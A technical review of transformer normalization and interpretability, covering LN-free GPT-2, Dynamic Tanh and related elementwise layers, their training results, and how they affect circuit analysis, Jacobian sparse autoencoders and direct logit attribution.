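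The proofs cover 1,280 listed prompts and took about 67 seconds. On every prompt, the circuit matches a simple reference program, and irrelevant changes to the text don't affect its answer. Removing any one of the three edges changes the answer on 640 prompts, so all three are necessary. The smallest certified radius is 0.01515, above the required 0.01.

Somani describes the verified object as "a constructed and calibrated artifact" and does not claim that the original model contains this circuit. The proofs cover only the 1,280 prompts, and the solver found that the circuit fails on an input outside this set. Removing normalization simplified the proofs, but Somani also had to replace learned attention, because the products of queries and keys were still too hard for the solver at this size.

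The study also gives some evidence of redundancy in a model without normalization. Before installing any programs, Somani replaced the outputs of both originally selected heads with zeros, and the model still chose the right quotation mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. Other routes through the network could almost always produce the right answer without those heads. These routes may have been active all along, so the test doesn't measure self-repair, but it shows that ablation can make a component look unimportant even when no normalization layer rescales the result.

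### Do findings transfer to the original model?

Whether findings transfer to the original GPT-2 matters more for some purposes than for others. Heimersheim mainly proposes the LN-free GPT-2 as a model organism, a system that researchers study because it is convenient. Nobody has fully explained how any capable language model works, so explaining an LN-free one would be a major step even if it differed from GPT-2. Exact DLA is a clear gain for this purpose. Researchers who want to explain GPT-2 itself also need evidence that the two models compute things in the same way, and Heimersheim writes that nobody knows whether they do.

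Some evidence suggests that models with and without normalization are closely similar. Fine-tuning was short compared with the original training, and the same confidence neurons can still be identified from the weights. In the test on 480 prompts, attribution patching gave very similar results across layers in all three models, which suggests that information about the names passes through similar positions and depths. However, patching the whole residual stream is a coarse test, because different sets of heads within a block could produce the same pattern.

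Removing normalization also stops the confidence neurons from working, and the first token's activation vector is no longer extremely long. These changes could affect circuits that seem unrelated to either. For example, fewer heads in LN-free GPT-2 Medium direct much of their attention to the first token, so some heads that were mostly idle on a given prompt may now move information between other tokens.

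Sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's activations down into many features with only a few active at a time, could provide a more detailed comparison. They suit LN-free models because the direct link between two features is a fixed number. If an earlier feature writes in direction $d$ with strength $a$ and a later feature reads direction $e$, the first contributes $a\,(e\cdot d)$ to the second's input, where $e\cdot d$ is the fixed link. An analyst could compute these direct links from the weights once instead of rescaling them for every token. Links that pass through attention or other MLPs would still depend on the prompt.

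This advantage appears largely untested so far. In 2024, Heimersheim mentioned two ongoing projects that were using the LN-free model. Baroni and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether LN removal helps methods for finding sparse circuits. There appear to be no published results on sparse autoencoders or automated circuit discovery in the released LN-free GPT-2 models. Somani removed normalization from a separately trained model.

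To test directly whether circuits transfer, researchers could search for the same circuit in the original, vanilla and LN-free models. Until someone does, they can use an LN-free model to form a hypothesis about GPT-2 and then check it by activation patching in the original, which doesn't require freezing any normalization scale.

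## How does Dynamic Tanh replace normalization, and how well do such models train?

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces the normalization layers from the first training step, so the model never learns to rely on them. It squashes each coordinate of the residual stream separately, so no coordinate's output depends on the others. But DyT is still nonlinear, unlike the fixed affine maps in an LN-free model. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced DyT in *Transformers without Normalization* and used it to train models for images, speech, DNA and text.

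### S-shaped curves

The idea for Dynamic Tanh came from plots of what LN does in trained networks. Zhu and colleagues plotted each coordinate's value before normalization against its value afterward, leaving out the gain and bias, for an image classifier (ViT-B), a speech model (wav2vec 2.0 Large) and an image generator (DiT-XL). The points lay close to a straight line in the early layers, but in most of the deeper layers they formed an S-shaped curve much like the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which is nearly straight around zero and flattens toward −1 and 1.

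For any single token, layer normalization (LN) maps inputs to outputs along a straight line with slope $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the token's coordinates. The S-shaped curve appears only when many tokens are plotted together. Tokens with extreme coordinates have a large $\sigma$, so their lines are flatter, and their points form the flat ends of the curve. About 99 percent of the points lie in the straight middle part. The extreme values, beyond about ±50 in the image classifier, come from only a few coordinates.

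The same squashing appears in RMSNorm when one coordinate of the vector $(3, 4, t)$ grows. The layer turns $t=5$ into 1.22, $t=12$ into 1.60 and $t=50$ into 1.72. The output stays below $\sqrt{3}\approx 1.73$ because a large coordinate also increases the divisor. Zhu and colleagues suspected that normalization is so useful because it squashes extreme values, and that a fixed S-shaped function could do this without computing any statistics.

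### The DyT layer

For an input vector $x$, the layer computes

$$\text{DyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh(\alpha x)+\beta$$

where tanh acts on each coordinate separately. The gain $\gamma$ and bias $\beta$ are the same as in LN and start at 1 and 0. The scale $\alpha$ is a single learned number per layer and normally starts at 0.5. With $\alpha=0.2$ and the gain and bias at their starting values, DyT turns (3, 4, 0) into about (0.54, 0.66, 0) and (3, 4, 12) into (0.54, 0.66, 0.98). The first two outputs no longer change when another component writes 12 to the third coordinate. In exchange, the layer treats the coordinate axes specially, so rotating its input no longer just rotates its output.

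One DyT layer replaces each normalization layer, including the final one, and the rest of the network stays the same. During training, $\alpha$ closely follows the inverse of the standard deviation of the layer's inputs. It therefore partly replaces $1/\sigma$, but has the same value for all tokens.

Both $\alpha$ and the tanh matter. When Zhu and colleagues removed $\alpha$, leaving the scale fixed, ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-classification dataset, fell from 82.5 to 81.1 percent. When they kept $\alpha$ but removed the tanh, accuracy reached 61.0 percent before training diverged. Other squashing functions also kept training stable. A straight line cut off at −1 and 1 gave 82.2 percent, and a sigmoid, which is S-shaped but not centered on zero, gave 81.6 percent.

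Language models needed two further changes. Without normalization, the initial activations were so small that training made little progress, so Zhu and colleagues multiplied the embeddings by a learned number that starts at $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. They also had to tune the starting value of $\alpha$, which made little difference in most other models. Wider models needed smaller values, and the layers before attention needed larger values than the rest. At a width of 1,024 the best starting value was 1.0 everywhere, while at 8,192 it was 0.2 before attention and 0.05 elsewhere. Varying the number of layers from 8 to 64 had almost no effect on the best values.

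### Results at full scale

On most tasks, DyT did about as well as normalization. ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 82.3 to 82.5 percent, and the larger ViT-L's rose from 83.1 to 83.6 percent. Results for self-supervised image models, speech and DNA were also close, differing by at most a few tenths of a point, or by at most 0.01 where the measure was loss. The largest image generator did slightly worse. Its Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far generated images are from real ones (lower is better), rose from 19.9 to 20.8.

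For text, Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models on 200 billion tokens of The Pile. The benchmark score below is the average over 15 tasks on which the models received no examples.

| Model | Starting α (attention / other) | Training loss, RMSNorm | Training loss, DyT | Benchmark score, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.513 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.6 / 0.15 | 1.53 | 1.54 | 0.529 |
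| LLaMA 34B | 0.2 / 0.05 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.536 |
| LLaMA 70B | 0.2 / 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.549 |

These are by far the largest models in this research. Removing LN from the biggest GPT-2 raises its loss by a few hundredths, while using DyT in the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't measurably raise its loss. But to choose $\alpha$, the researchers trained each model on 30 billion tokens, 15 percent of the full run, for every value they tried, and then compared the losses.

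DyT doesn't replace every kind of normalization equally well. In ResNet-50, an older image network, replacing batch normalization with DyT lowered accuracy from 76.2 to 68.9 percent.

### Deriving DyT from RMSNorm

Zhu and colleagues chose tanh because of its shape, but Stollenwerk (2025) derived it from RMSNorm, with some approximations, in *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions*.

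Write RMSNorm without its gain as $y=x/r$, where $r$ is the RMS of a vector with $d$ coordinates. Changing coordinate $j$ of the input changes coordinate $i$ of the output at the rate

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j}=\frac{1}{r}\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac{y_iy_j}{d}\right)$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. For $i\neq j$, this is the effect of one coordinate on another through the shared divisor. An elementwise function can't have such effects, so the derivation drops them. That leaves each coordinate's own derivative:

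$$\frac{dy}{dx}=\frac{1}{r}\left(1-\frac{y^2}{d}\right)$$

The remaining problem is that $r$ still depends on the whole vector. If we hold $1/r$ constant and require that $y=0$ when $x=0$, we can integrate:

$$\int_0^y\frac{du}{1-u^2/d}=\frac{x}{r}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sqrt d\,\operatorname{artanh}\!\frac{y}{\sqrt d}=\frac{x}{r}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad y=\sqrt d\,\tanh(\alpha x),\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{r\sqrt d}$$

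This is DyT, with the factor $\sqrt d$ left for the gain to absorb. Since $r\sqrt d$ is the vector's length, $\alpha$ stands for the inverse of a typical length. (Stollenwerk's printed equations set the length to $1/\sqrt\alpha$, but the result requires $1/\alpha$.)

Holding $r$ constant is not quite consistent, because $r$ grows when $x$ does. Stollenwerk avoids this by making the approximation in the RMSNorm formula itself instead of in its derivative. One can separate a coordinate from the others in the divisor:

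$$y_i=\sqrt d\,\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^2+\sum_{k\neq i}x_k^2}}$$

Replacing the sum over the other coordinates with a constant $C$ gives an elementwise function called the Dynamic Inverse Square Root Unit, or DyISRU:

$$\text{DyISRU}(x)=\sqrt d\,\frac{x}{\sqrt{x^2+C}}$$

In the vector (3, 4, 12), the squares of the first two coordinates add up to 25. With $C$ set to this sum, DyISRU turns the 12 into 1.60, exactly as RMSNorm does. A DyT layer with the same upper limit, $\sqrt3$, and the same slope at zero gives $\sqrt3\tanh(12/5)\approx1.70$, because it approaches that limit too quickly to match RMSNorm.

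Stollenwerk compared the two functions in a simulation that started with 100 normally distributed values and raised the largest in steps of 5 to make it an increasingly extreme outlier. When fitted to RMSNorm's outputs for the outlier, DyT had an average error of 0.33 on a scale with a maximum of 10, and DyISRU's was below 0.01. The simulation's design favors DyISRU because the other 99 values never change, so a single $C$ can be exactly right.

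In a real layer, no single $C$ fits every coordinate and token. For the 3 in (3, 4, 12), the squares of the other coordinates sum to 160, so using $C=25$ gives 0.89 instead of the correct 0.40. DyISRU treats outliers more like normalization does, but it can't reproduce the changes of scale that affect ordinary coordinates.

### Derf

Stollenwerk didn't train any models. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues searched for the best elementwise replacement for normalization, and they trained models with a function of the same shape as DyISRU. With that function, ViT-B reached 82.3 percent accuracy on ImageNet, the same as with LN, compared with 82.6 percent with tanh. The function also did worse than tanh in both image generators they tested. Resembling normalization more closely doesn't seem to make a function better for training.

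Chen and colleagues first changed functions in controlled ways to see which properties mattered. Shifting a function up or down by 2 made training fail, and so did making it flat between −3 and 3. Functions that rise and then fall again trained but were less accurate. Unbounded functions could work if they grew slowly enough, like a logarithm, but linear functions failed. The best functions were therefore roughly centered on zero, bounded, responsive around zero, and always rising or always falling.

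They then generated candidates with these properties from common mathematical functions. The best was the error function, erf, an S-shaped curve that comes from the normal distribution. The resulting layer, Dynamic erf or Derf, is

$$\text{Derf}(x)=\gamma\odot\text{erf}(\alpha x+s)+\beta,\qquad \text{erf}(u)=\frac{2}{\sqrt\pi}\int_0^u e^{-t^2}\,dt$$

with one learned shift $s$ per layer. The shift accounts for some of the improvement. Without it, erf reaches 82.6 percent on ViT-B and tanh 82.5 percent.

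| Model and measure | Normalization | DyT | Derf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, ImageNet accuracy | 82.3% | 82.5% | 82.8% |
| ViT-L, ImageNet accuracy | 83.1% | 83.6% | 83.8% |
| DiT-XL, Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) | 19.94 | 20.83 | 18.92 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, validation loss | 1.92 | 1.91 | 1.90 |
| Caduceus (DNA), accuracy | 86.9% | 86.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, validation loss | 2.94 | 2.97 | 2.94 |

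The search used ViT-B and two smaller image generators, so the gains on images may partly come from picking the best of many candidates on the same test. Speech and DNA are fairer tests, and the gains there are smaller, while on text Derf only matches LN.

Chen and colleagues also measured how well the finished models fit their own training data. In all ten models they compared, normalization gave the lowest training loss, followed by Derf and then DyT. For GPT-2 the losses were 2.948, 2.970 and 2.982. They conclude that because elementwise functions can't adapt to each input, models that use them fit their training data less well but generalize better. If so, language models should benefit less than image classifiers, since language models usually see each text only a few times and have little chance to overfit.

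### Smaller models and shorter training

Other researchers have since found that DyT does worse than normalization in smaller language models. Byun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent*, trained Llama-style models on about 20 tokens per parameter, close to what scaling laws recommend for a given compute budget. With 374 million parameters, the validation loss was 3.216 for RMSNorm and 3.299 for DyT. The gap shrank at a billion parameters, where the losses were 2.877 and 2.894. They trained each model once, and they chose each method's settings on the larger model and reused them for the smaller one. This could have hurt DyT at the smaller size, because its best $\alpha$ depends on width.

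In *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?*, Verma (2026) tested how the effect of replacing LN with DyT depends on the amount of training data. Verma trained GPT-2-style models with 64 million to 3.78 billion parameters for 5,000 steps on subsets of Wikipedia text containing 1 million to 118 million tokens, with three random seeds each. The table shows how much the replacement changed the validation loss.

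| Parameters | 1 million tokens | 10 million tokens | 118 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million | −27.3% | +5.9% | +18.8% |
| 124 million | −9.6% | −12.3% | +12.8% |
| 354 million | +4.3% | −24.1% | +13.4% |
| 1.3 billion | +2.1% | −1.8% | +10.4% |
| 3.78 billion | +1.7% | not run | +27.9% |

DyT's largest benefit came from reducing overfitting. The 64-million-parameter model with LN went through the 1-million-token dataset about 160 times and memorized it, with a training loss of 0.12 and a validation loss of 9.38. With DyT, the validation loss was 6.82, which is much better but still very poor. Stopping the LN model's training earlier might have helped too. With 118 million tokens, the same model went through the data only about 1.4 times, so it had little chance to memorize it, and DyT raised the loss from 3.63 to 4.31.

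Verma attributes both effects to saturation. Where tanh is nearly flat, different inputs give almost the same output, so the model loses information. This limits memorization when data is scarce, but it also limits learning when there is more data. With the smallest dataset, 49 percent of tanh inputs were in the flat region ($|\alpha x|>2$), compared with 23 percent with the largest. Replacing tanh with a straight line cut off at fixed limits produced the same pattern. On the largest dataset, a normal model with heavy dropout, which randomly switches off units during training to limit overfitting, reached about the same loss as DyT.

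However, some of DyT's disadvantage on the larger datasets may come from poorly chosen starting values. Raising $\alpha$ reduced the disadvantage with 118 million tokens. For a given input, a smaller $\alpha$ keeps tanh further from its flat ends, although Verma describes it as causing more saturation and takes the result as evidence for the saturation explanation. A smaller $\alpha$ also makes the layer's output smaller, so the models may have had weak signals early in training, as the LLaMA models did before Zhu and colleagues rescaled their embeddings.

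Results from Chen and colleagues' 124-million-parameter GPT-2 support this caution. After they tuned $\alpha$, DyT was 1 percent worse than LN, compared with 12.8 percent worse in Verma's model of the same size. The two experiments also differed in data and training length, so tuning may not explain the whole difference.

Slow learning could also explain part of it. Verma also tested DyT with differential attention, which subtracts one attention pattern from another. This combination was 0.89 worse than differential attention with LN after 5,000 steps and 0.46 worse after 10,000.

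Abouzeid (2026) found a similar early gap in *Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* In a Llama-style model with a billion parameters, DyT was 0.32 behind RMSNorm after a billion training tokens. DyT's $\alpha$ started at 0.5 before attention and 0.3 before the MLPs, while Zhu and colleagues had found that 1.0 and 0.5 worked best for models of that width.

The next table lists DyT language-model losses from four of these studies. The losses from Zhu and colleagues are training losses, and the others are validation losses. The datasets differ, so only the gaps are comparable across rows.

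| Study | Parameters | Training tokens | Normalization | DyT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 70 billion | 200 billion | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0.00 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 7 billion | 200 billion | 1.59 | 1.60 | 0.01 |
| Byun and colleagues | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.877 | 2.894 | 0.017 |
| Byun and colleagues | 374 million | 7.5 billion | 3.216 | 3.299 | 0.083 |
| Abouzeid | 1 billion | 1 billion | 3.883 | 4.201 | 0.318 |
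| Verma | 64 million | 118 million, repeated 1.4 times | 3.631 | 4.313 | 0.682 |

The gap shrinks as models get larger and train for longer. Comparing the two models with a billion parameters suggests that training length matters on its own, although their data and settings also differ. The number of tokens per parameter can't be the whole explanation, because the 70-billion-parameter model matched RMSNorm with only about three. Interpretability researchers often want small models that take little compute to train, and DyT has done worst on these.

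### Instability

DyT can also make training less reliable. When Verma trained a small Llama-style model six times with DyT, two runs barely improved. Further tests suggested that the cause was SwiGLU, an MLP design that multiplies two projections of its input together and can therefore produce very large values. All three runs with a different gating function succeeded. But Zhu and colleagues' LLaMA models also combine DyT with SwiGLU, as do Abouzeid's, and none of them collapsed.

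The training algorithm matters too. Most of these experiments used AdamW, a variant of Adam. Abouzeid compared it with Muon, a newer algorithm that changes each weight matrix by an equal amount in all directions. The experiment tested both algorithms with each of three layers, using three seeds per combination and 1,000 steps per run.

| Validation loss | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 3.883 | 3.322 |
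| DyT | 4.201 | 3.541 |
| Derf | 4.192 | 4.289 |

DyT and Derf perform almost equally well under AdamW, but Muon helps DyT and slightly hurts Derf. The weights grew about twice as fast under Muon, which made the inputs to the layers larger. Derf's error function flattens sooner than DyT's tanh, reaching 99 percent of its maximum at 1.82 instead of 2.65. Near the end of training, 83 percent of Derf's outputs in the last block were saturated under Muon, compared with 10 percent under AdamW.

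Derf's learned $\alpha$ could shrink to compensate, but the gradient for $\alpha$ is nearly zero where the function is flat. Lowering the starting $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.3 removed about 80 percent of Derf's gap to RMSNorm under Muon. These runs didn't crash, and the gap was only 0.13 after 100 steps, so the problem could easily go unnoticed in a short trial.

Depth is another possible source of instability. Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, calculated how much gradients grow on their way back from the last block, $B$, to an earlier block, $b$, before training begins. The average squared growth is approximately

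$$\left(\frac{B}{b}\right)^{\zeta}\ \text{with LN},\qquad e^{(\sqrt B-\sqrt b)/\sqrt\lambda}\ \text{with DyT or Derf}$$

where $\zeta$ is at most 1, and $\zeta$ and $\lambda$ depend on how large the initial weights are. In a deep enough network, the second expression grows much faster.

The difference comes from the layer's slope. In both kinds of network, the mean square $q$ of the residual stream's coordinates grows in proportion to depth. LN divides by the standard deviation, so its average squared slope is $1/q$. With tanh, only coordinates near zero have a noticeable slope, and their share falls more slowly, as $1/\sqrt q$. Each MLP layer multiplies the squared gradient by 1 plus a number proportional to this average squared slope. Over $b$ blocks with LN, these numbers add up to roughly a multiple of $\log b$, so the squared gradient grows as a power of $b$. With tanh, they add up to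 roughly a multiple of $\sqrt b$, so it grows exponentially in $\sqrt b$.

Measurements in an untrained image transformer with 128 blocks agreed well with the theory, usually within 25 percent in the middle and later blocks. In short training runs on small images, Derf models learned more slowly as Alekseev added blocks and eventually failed to learn, while models with LN were barely affected. A smaller starting $\alpha$ let Derf models train at greater depth, but a value as low as 0.1 slowed learning. Alekseev ran each setting only once, usually for 10 to 20 epochs, so these results show where training breaks down but not how well fully trained models would perform.

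The theory fits the small $\alpha$ that the 80-layer LLaMA 70B needed. But it also suggests that deeper models need smaller values, while Zhu and colleagues found that only width mattered. Alekseev's calculation covers networks at initialization in which every token attends equally to all others, so it may not describe language models well once training begins.

One way to prevent saturation is to measure each token's scale again. Byun and colleagues do this in a layer called BHyT, which in its basic form computes

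$$\text{BHyT}(x)=\gamma\odot\tanh\!\left(\frac{\lambda}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}\right)$$

where $\lambda$ and $\kappa$ are fixed settings, unrelated to Alekseev's $\lambda$. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1 percent of a vector's coordinates can be more than ten times its RMS, so with $\kappa=10$ at least 99 percent of the inputs to tanh stay between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$. In the billion-parameter model, BHyT had a loss of 2.802, better than both RMSNorm and DyT. To save time, the second such layer in each block estimates the scale from the first one's measurement and the attention weights.

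BHyT helps little with interpretability because it brings back RMSNorm's divisor. Abouzeid tested a correction for Derf that avoids this by using one running average of the scale for all tokens. The correction closed 84 percent of the loss gap under Muon, and the layer is still an elementwise function at each training step.

### Training with nothing in place of normalization

A simpler approach is to leave out normalization without replacing it. Noa Nabeshima's TinyModel, the four-layer language model that Heimersheim mentions, has no normalization layers. No one appears to have published a much larger language model trained without them from the start.

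The experiments with elementwise functions suggest that this is because something has to limit extreme values while the network is learning, even though a trained GPT-2 can adapt to fixed affine maps afterward. DyT without the tanh only multiplies its input by learned constants, which could be folded into the next layer, and it diverged in both image classifiers that Zhu and colleagues tried. Chen and colleagues saw the same failure with a linear function, but clipping it at −1 and 1 let the model reach 82.2 percent on ImageNet. A four-layer model has few layers in which extreme values can build up.

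Other methods try to control activations through the weights. Zhu and colleagues tested two, Fixup and SkipInit, that choose the initial weights to avoid large activations. Both needed much lower learning rates, and ViT-B reached only 77.2 percent accuracy with Fixup and 74.1 percent with SkipInit, compared with 82.3 percent with LN. A third method, σReparam, limits how much each weight matrix can stretch a vector throughout training, and it reached 82.5 percent. It could suit interpretability better than DyT because the weights are constant after training and the method adds no tanh or per-token scale. But Zhu and colleagues tested it only on image models.

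## Does Dynamic Tanh make a model easier to divide into circuits?

Dynamic Tanh (DyT) makes a model easier to divide by coordinate, but not into circuits, which are made of components. Changing one coordinate of a DyT layer's input doesn't affect how the layer transforms the others, as it would with normalization. But most components write to many of the same coordinates, and applying tanh to the sum of their contributions is not the same as applying it to each contribution and adding the results.

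### One shared scale or many separate curves

A layer's Jacobian is a matrix of slopes that shows how strongly each output coordinate responds to a small change in each input coordinate. Stollenwerk's derivation of DyT started from these slopes for RMSNorm. Without the gains, the full matrices for RMSNorm and DyT are

$$J_{\text{RMS}}=\frac{1}{r}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{d\,r^2}\right),\qquad J_{\text{DyT}}=\text{diag}\big(\alpha(1-\tanh^2(\alpha x_i))\big)$$

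where $r$ is the RMS of $x$, $d$ is the number of coordinates and $I$ is the identity matrix. For the vector (3, 4, 12), with $\alpha=0.2$, they are approximately

$$J_{\text{RMS}}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.126&-0.009&-0.028\\-0.009&0.121&-0.038\\-0.028&-0.038&0.020\end{pmatrix},\qquad J_{\text{DyT}}\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.142&0&0\\0&0.112&0\\0&0&0.006\end{pmatrix}$$

In RMSNorm, a small increase in the third coordinate lowers the second output almost twice as much as it raises the third. In DyT, the same increase affects only the third output, and only slightly, because tanh is nearly flat at that value.

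If a component adds a small vector $c$ to $x$, the output of RMSNorm changes by

$$J_{\text{RMS}}\,c=\frac{1}{r}\left(c-\frac{x\cdot c}{d\,r^2}\,x\right)$$

The first term is the change that an analyst would predict with the scale frozen. The second comes from the change in scale and is zero if $c$ is perpendicular to $x$. DyT removes this shared effect but gives every coordinate its own nonlinear curve.

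This helps most when components write to different coordinates. In the earlier example, one component wrote (3, 4, 0) and another wrote (0, 0, 12), so DyT separates them perfectly. But an attention head normally writes through a matrix that can reach every coordinate, so in a model with 768 coordinates, removing one head usually changes the inputs to all 768 tanh functions.

### Easier Jacobians between features

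A diagonal Jacobian also reduces the compute needed to calculate how features in one part of a model affect features in another. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use such calculations to look for simpler circuits inside MLPs. They train one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on an MLP's input and another on its output. Besides training the SAEs to reconstruct activations, they penalize the absolute slopes between the two sets of features, which favors output features that each depend on only a few input features.

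With about 32,000 features on each side and 1,000 tokens in a batch, the full set of slopes would have around a trillion entries. But the SAEs keep only the $k$ most active features for each token, so at most $k^2$ slopes per token can be nonzero. Farnik and colleagues derived a formula that calculates them with three matrix multiplications and a few operations that take less compute.

A slope describes only the effect of small changes, but in Pythia-410M it usually predicted the effect of large ones too. For 97.7 percent of pairs, the slope almost exactly predicted how much the output feature changed when the researchers subtracted 1 from the input feature, whose median value was 2.5.

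Their method covers only the MLP itself, with no normalization layer between the two SAEs. If the first SAE describes the residual stream instead, the path to the second also passes through normalization. Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *SCALAR*, replaced LN with DyT to make this case manageable. Their formula for the slopes between active features is

$$J=W_{\text{enc}}\big(I+W_2D_\phi W_1D_{\text{DyT}}\big)W_{\text{dec}}$$

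$W_{\text{dec}}$ turns the first SAE's features into a residual-stream vector, and $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the block's output into the second SAE's features. The identity matrix represents the residual stream passing through unchanged. The other term represents the MLP, where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the weight matrices and the diagonal matrix $D_\phi$ contains the slopes of the activation function. DyT adds only one more diagonal matrix.

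Fillingham and colleagues estimate that, for 1,024 tokens in a model as wide as GPT-2 Small, DyT's slopes take up 3 MB of memory and LN's take up 768 MB. They conclude that LN is impractical inside a training loop. Their DyT estimate assumes four bytes per number, and at that size LN's slopes would take up about 2.25 GB, not 768 MB.

However, nobody needs to store the full matrix. For RMSNorm, one can multiply the Jacobian by the decoder matrix directly:

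$$J_{\text{RMS}}W_{\text{dec}}=\frac{1}{r}\left(W_{\text{dec}}-\frac{x\,(x^\top W_{\text{dec}})}{d\,r^2}\right)$$

This takes one extra row of dot products and one subtraction, and LN adds only a mean subtraction. DyT simplifies the formula, but the extra computation for LN's Jacobian is not a strong reason to change the model. Fillingham and colleagues also mention removing LN entirely, which would leave a fixed matrix in place of $D_{\text{DyT}}$.

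### The SCALAR benchmark

Fillingham and colleagues tested SAEs on a toy model with 216,000 parameters, four blocks and a 64-dimensional residual stream. The model predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. They fine-tuned it to use DyT instead of LN.

SCALAR measures how many connections between two SAEs matter to the model's predictions. It ranks the connections by importance, keeps only the strongest, and measures how far the predictions move from the original model's. Repeating this for different numbers of connections gives a curve, and the score is the area under it. A low score means that a few connections are enough. A relative score divides this area by the number of possible connections.

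The baseline was an ordinary TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features. The researchers compared it with Jacobian SAEs and with their own Staircase SAEs, which reuse features from earlier layers and add new ones at each layer.

The published totals contain a unit error. Scores for the first two layers are in units of 10,000 and those for the last two are in units of 100,000, but the totals add the printed numbers without converting them. The last column of the table below gives the corrected totals.

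| Part of the model between the SAEs | Comparison with TopK | Published improvement | Corrected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP only | Jacobian SAE | 8.54% | 1.1% |
| DyT, MLP and the stream around them | Staircase SAE, absolute score | 19.24% | 3.1% |
| DyT, MLP and the stream around them | Staircase SAE, relative score | 59.67% | 51.7% |
| Whole transformer block | Staircase SAE, absolute score | −29.46% | −63.8% |
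| Whole transformer block | Staircase SAE, relative score | 63.15% | 72.0% |

The corrected improvement for Jacobian SAEs is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. They did better than TopK SAEs in the two middle layers and worse in the first and last. Staircase SAEs have better relative scores partly because they have between 2 and 20 times as many possible connections, which makes the divisor larger. Their absolute scores across whole transformer blocks were worse in three of the four layers.

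None of these results isolates the effect of DyT. All the SAEs in the table were trained on the same DyT model, with no matching LN model for comparison. The Jacobian SAE results cover only the MLP, where the original method would have worked without DyT. Fillingham and colleagues derived the formula for the larger path but published no Jacobian SAE scores for it. Their follow-up on GPT-2 Small compared only TopK and Staircase SAEs, and found a 38.7 percent improvement in the relative score. Staircase SAEs don't need the Jacobian formula, so that comparison doesn't test DyT either.

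### Contributions to the same coordinate don't add

Suppose two components each write 1 to the same coordinate, and $\alpha=0.5$. Together they produce $\tanh(1)\approx0.76$. Each alone would produce $\tanh(0.5)\approx0.46$, so their separate outputs add up to 0.92 rather than 0.76. Removing either one lowers the output by 0.30, so the two reductions add up to only 0.60.

The problem gets worse when tanh saturates. If both components write 4, the output is 0.999, and removing one lowers it only to 0.964. Ablating either one alone would therefore make it look unimportant, although removing both would reduce the output to zero. This resembles the self-repair that RMSNorm causes when its scale shrinks, but DyT's occurs separately in each coordinate. No one appears to have measured how much self-repair DyT causes in a trained model.

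The same problem affects direct logit attribution. Let $r$ now stand for the final residual stream, $c$ for a component's output, and $u$ for a token's unembedding vector with the gain folded in. The component's direct effect on the logit is

$$\text{DE}(c)=\sum_i u_i\big[\tanh(\alpha r_i)-\tanh(\alpha(r_i-c_i))\big]$$

With Dynamic Tanh, a component's effect on a logit is an exact sum over coordinates, which RMSNorm allows only if the scale is frozen. But unlike in an LN-free model, the effects of different components don't add up to the logit.

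How much this matters depends on the size of the inputs. As long as $\alpha x$ stays between −0.2 and 0.2, tanh differs from a straight line by at most about 1.3 percent, so contributions are nearly additive. In Verma's small language models, however, a large share of the inputs fell where the curve is nearly flat.

### Features change direction

Interpretability researchers often represent a feature as a direction in the residual stream and its strength as the length of the vector in that direction. RMSNorm without its gain changes only the length of the whole residual stream vector, while DyT generally changes its direction too.

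RMSNorm gives the same output for a feature vector of (3, 4, 0) as for one ten times larger, (30, 40, 0), and keeps the coordinates in the ratio 3 to 4. With $\alpha=0.2$, DyT maps the first to (0.54, 0.66, 0) and the second to almost exactly (1, 1, 0). As the feature gets stronger, its larger coordinates saturate first, so the output changes direction and its nonzero coordinates approach equal magnitude.

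A later component that doesn't respond to the feature under RMSNorm can therefore respond to it under DyT. If the component reads the direction (4, −3, 0), which is perpendicular to (3, 4, 0), its reading is always zero under RMSNorm. Under DyT, the reading is about 0.16 for the weaker vector and 1.0 for the stronger one.

A feature does keep its direction if it lies along a single axis, or if its nonzero coordinates all have the same absolute value and nothing else is in the residual stream. But other features usually write to the same coordinates and push some of those coordinates further along the tanh curve than others, so adding a feature can change the output in different directions on different tokens.

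### Linearizing DyT takes more constants

An analyst can still make a DyT layer linear for a particular prompt. In place of RMSNorm's factor $1/r$, each coordinate gets its own multiplier:

$$m_i=\frac{\tanh(\alpha x_i)}{x_i}$$

If $x_i=0$, the multiplier is $\alpha$. Holding the multipliers constant reproduces the layer's output exactly and splits it among components. In the example with two writes of 1, each write gets credit for 0.38 of the 0.76 output. Removing one write would leave 0.38 if the multiplier stayed constant, but the real layer outputs 0.46.

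For each token, this takes one constant per normalization layer with RMSNorm, and one per coordinate in each layer with DyT. A model the size of GPT-2 Small, with 25 normalization layers and 768 coordinates, would need 25 constants per token with RMSNorm and 19,200 with DyT. A computer can easily store that many constants, but they make circuits harder to describe in general terms.

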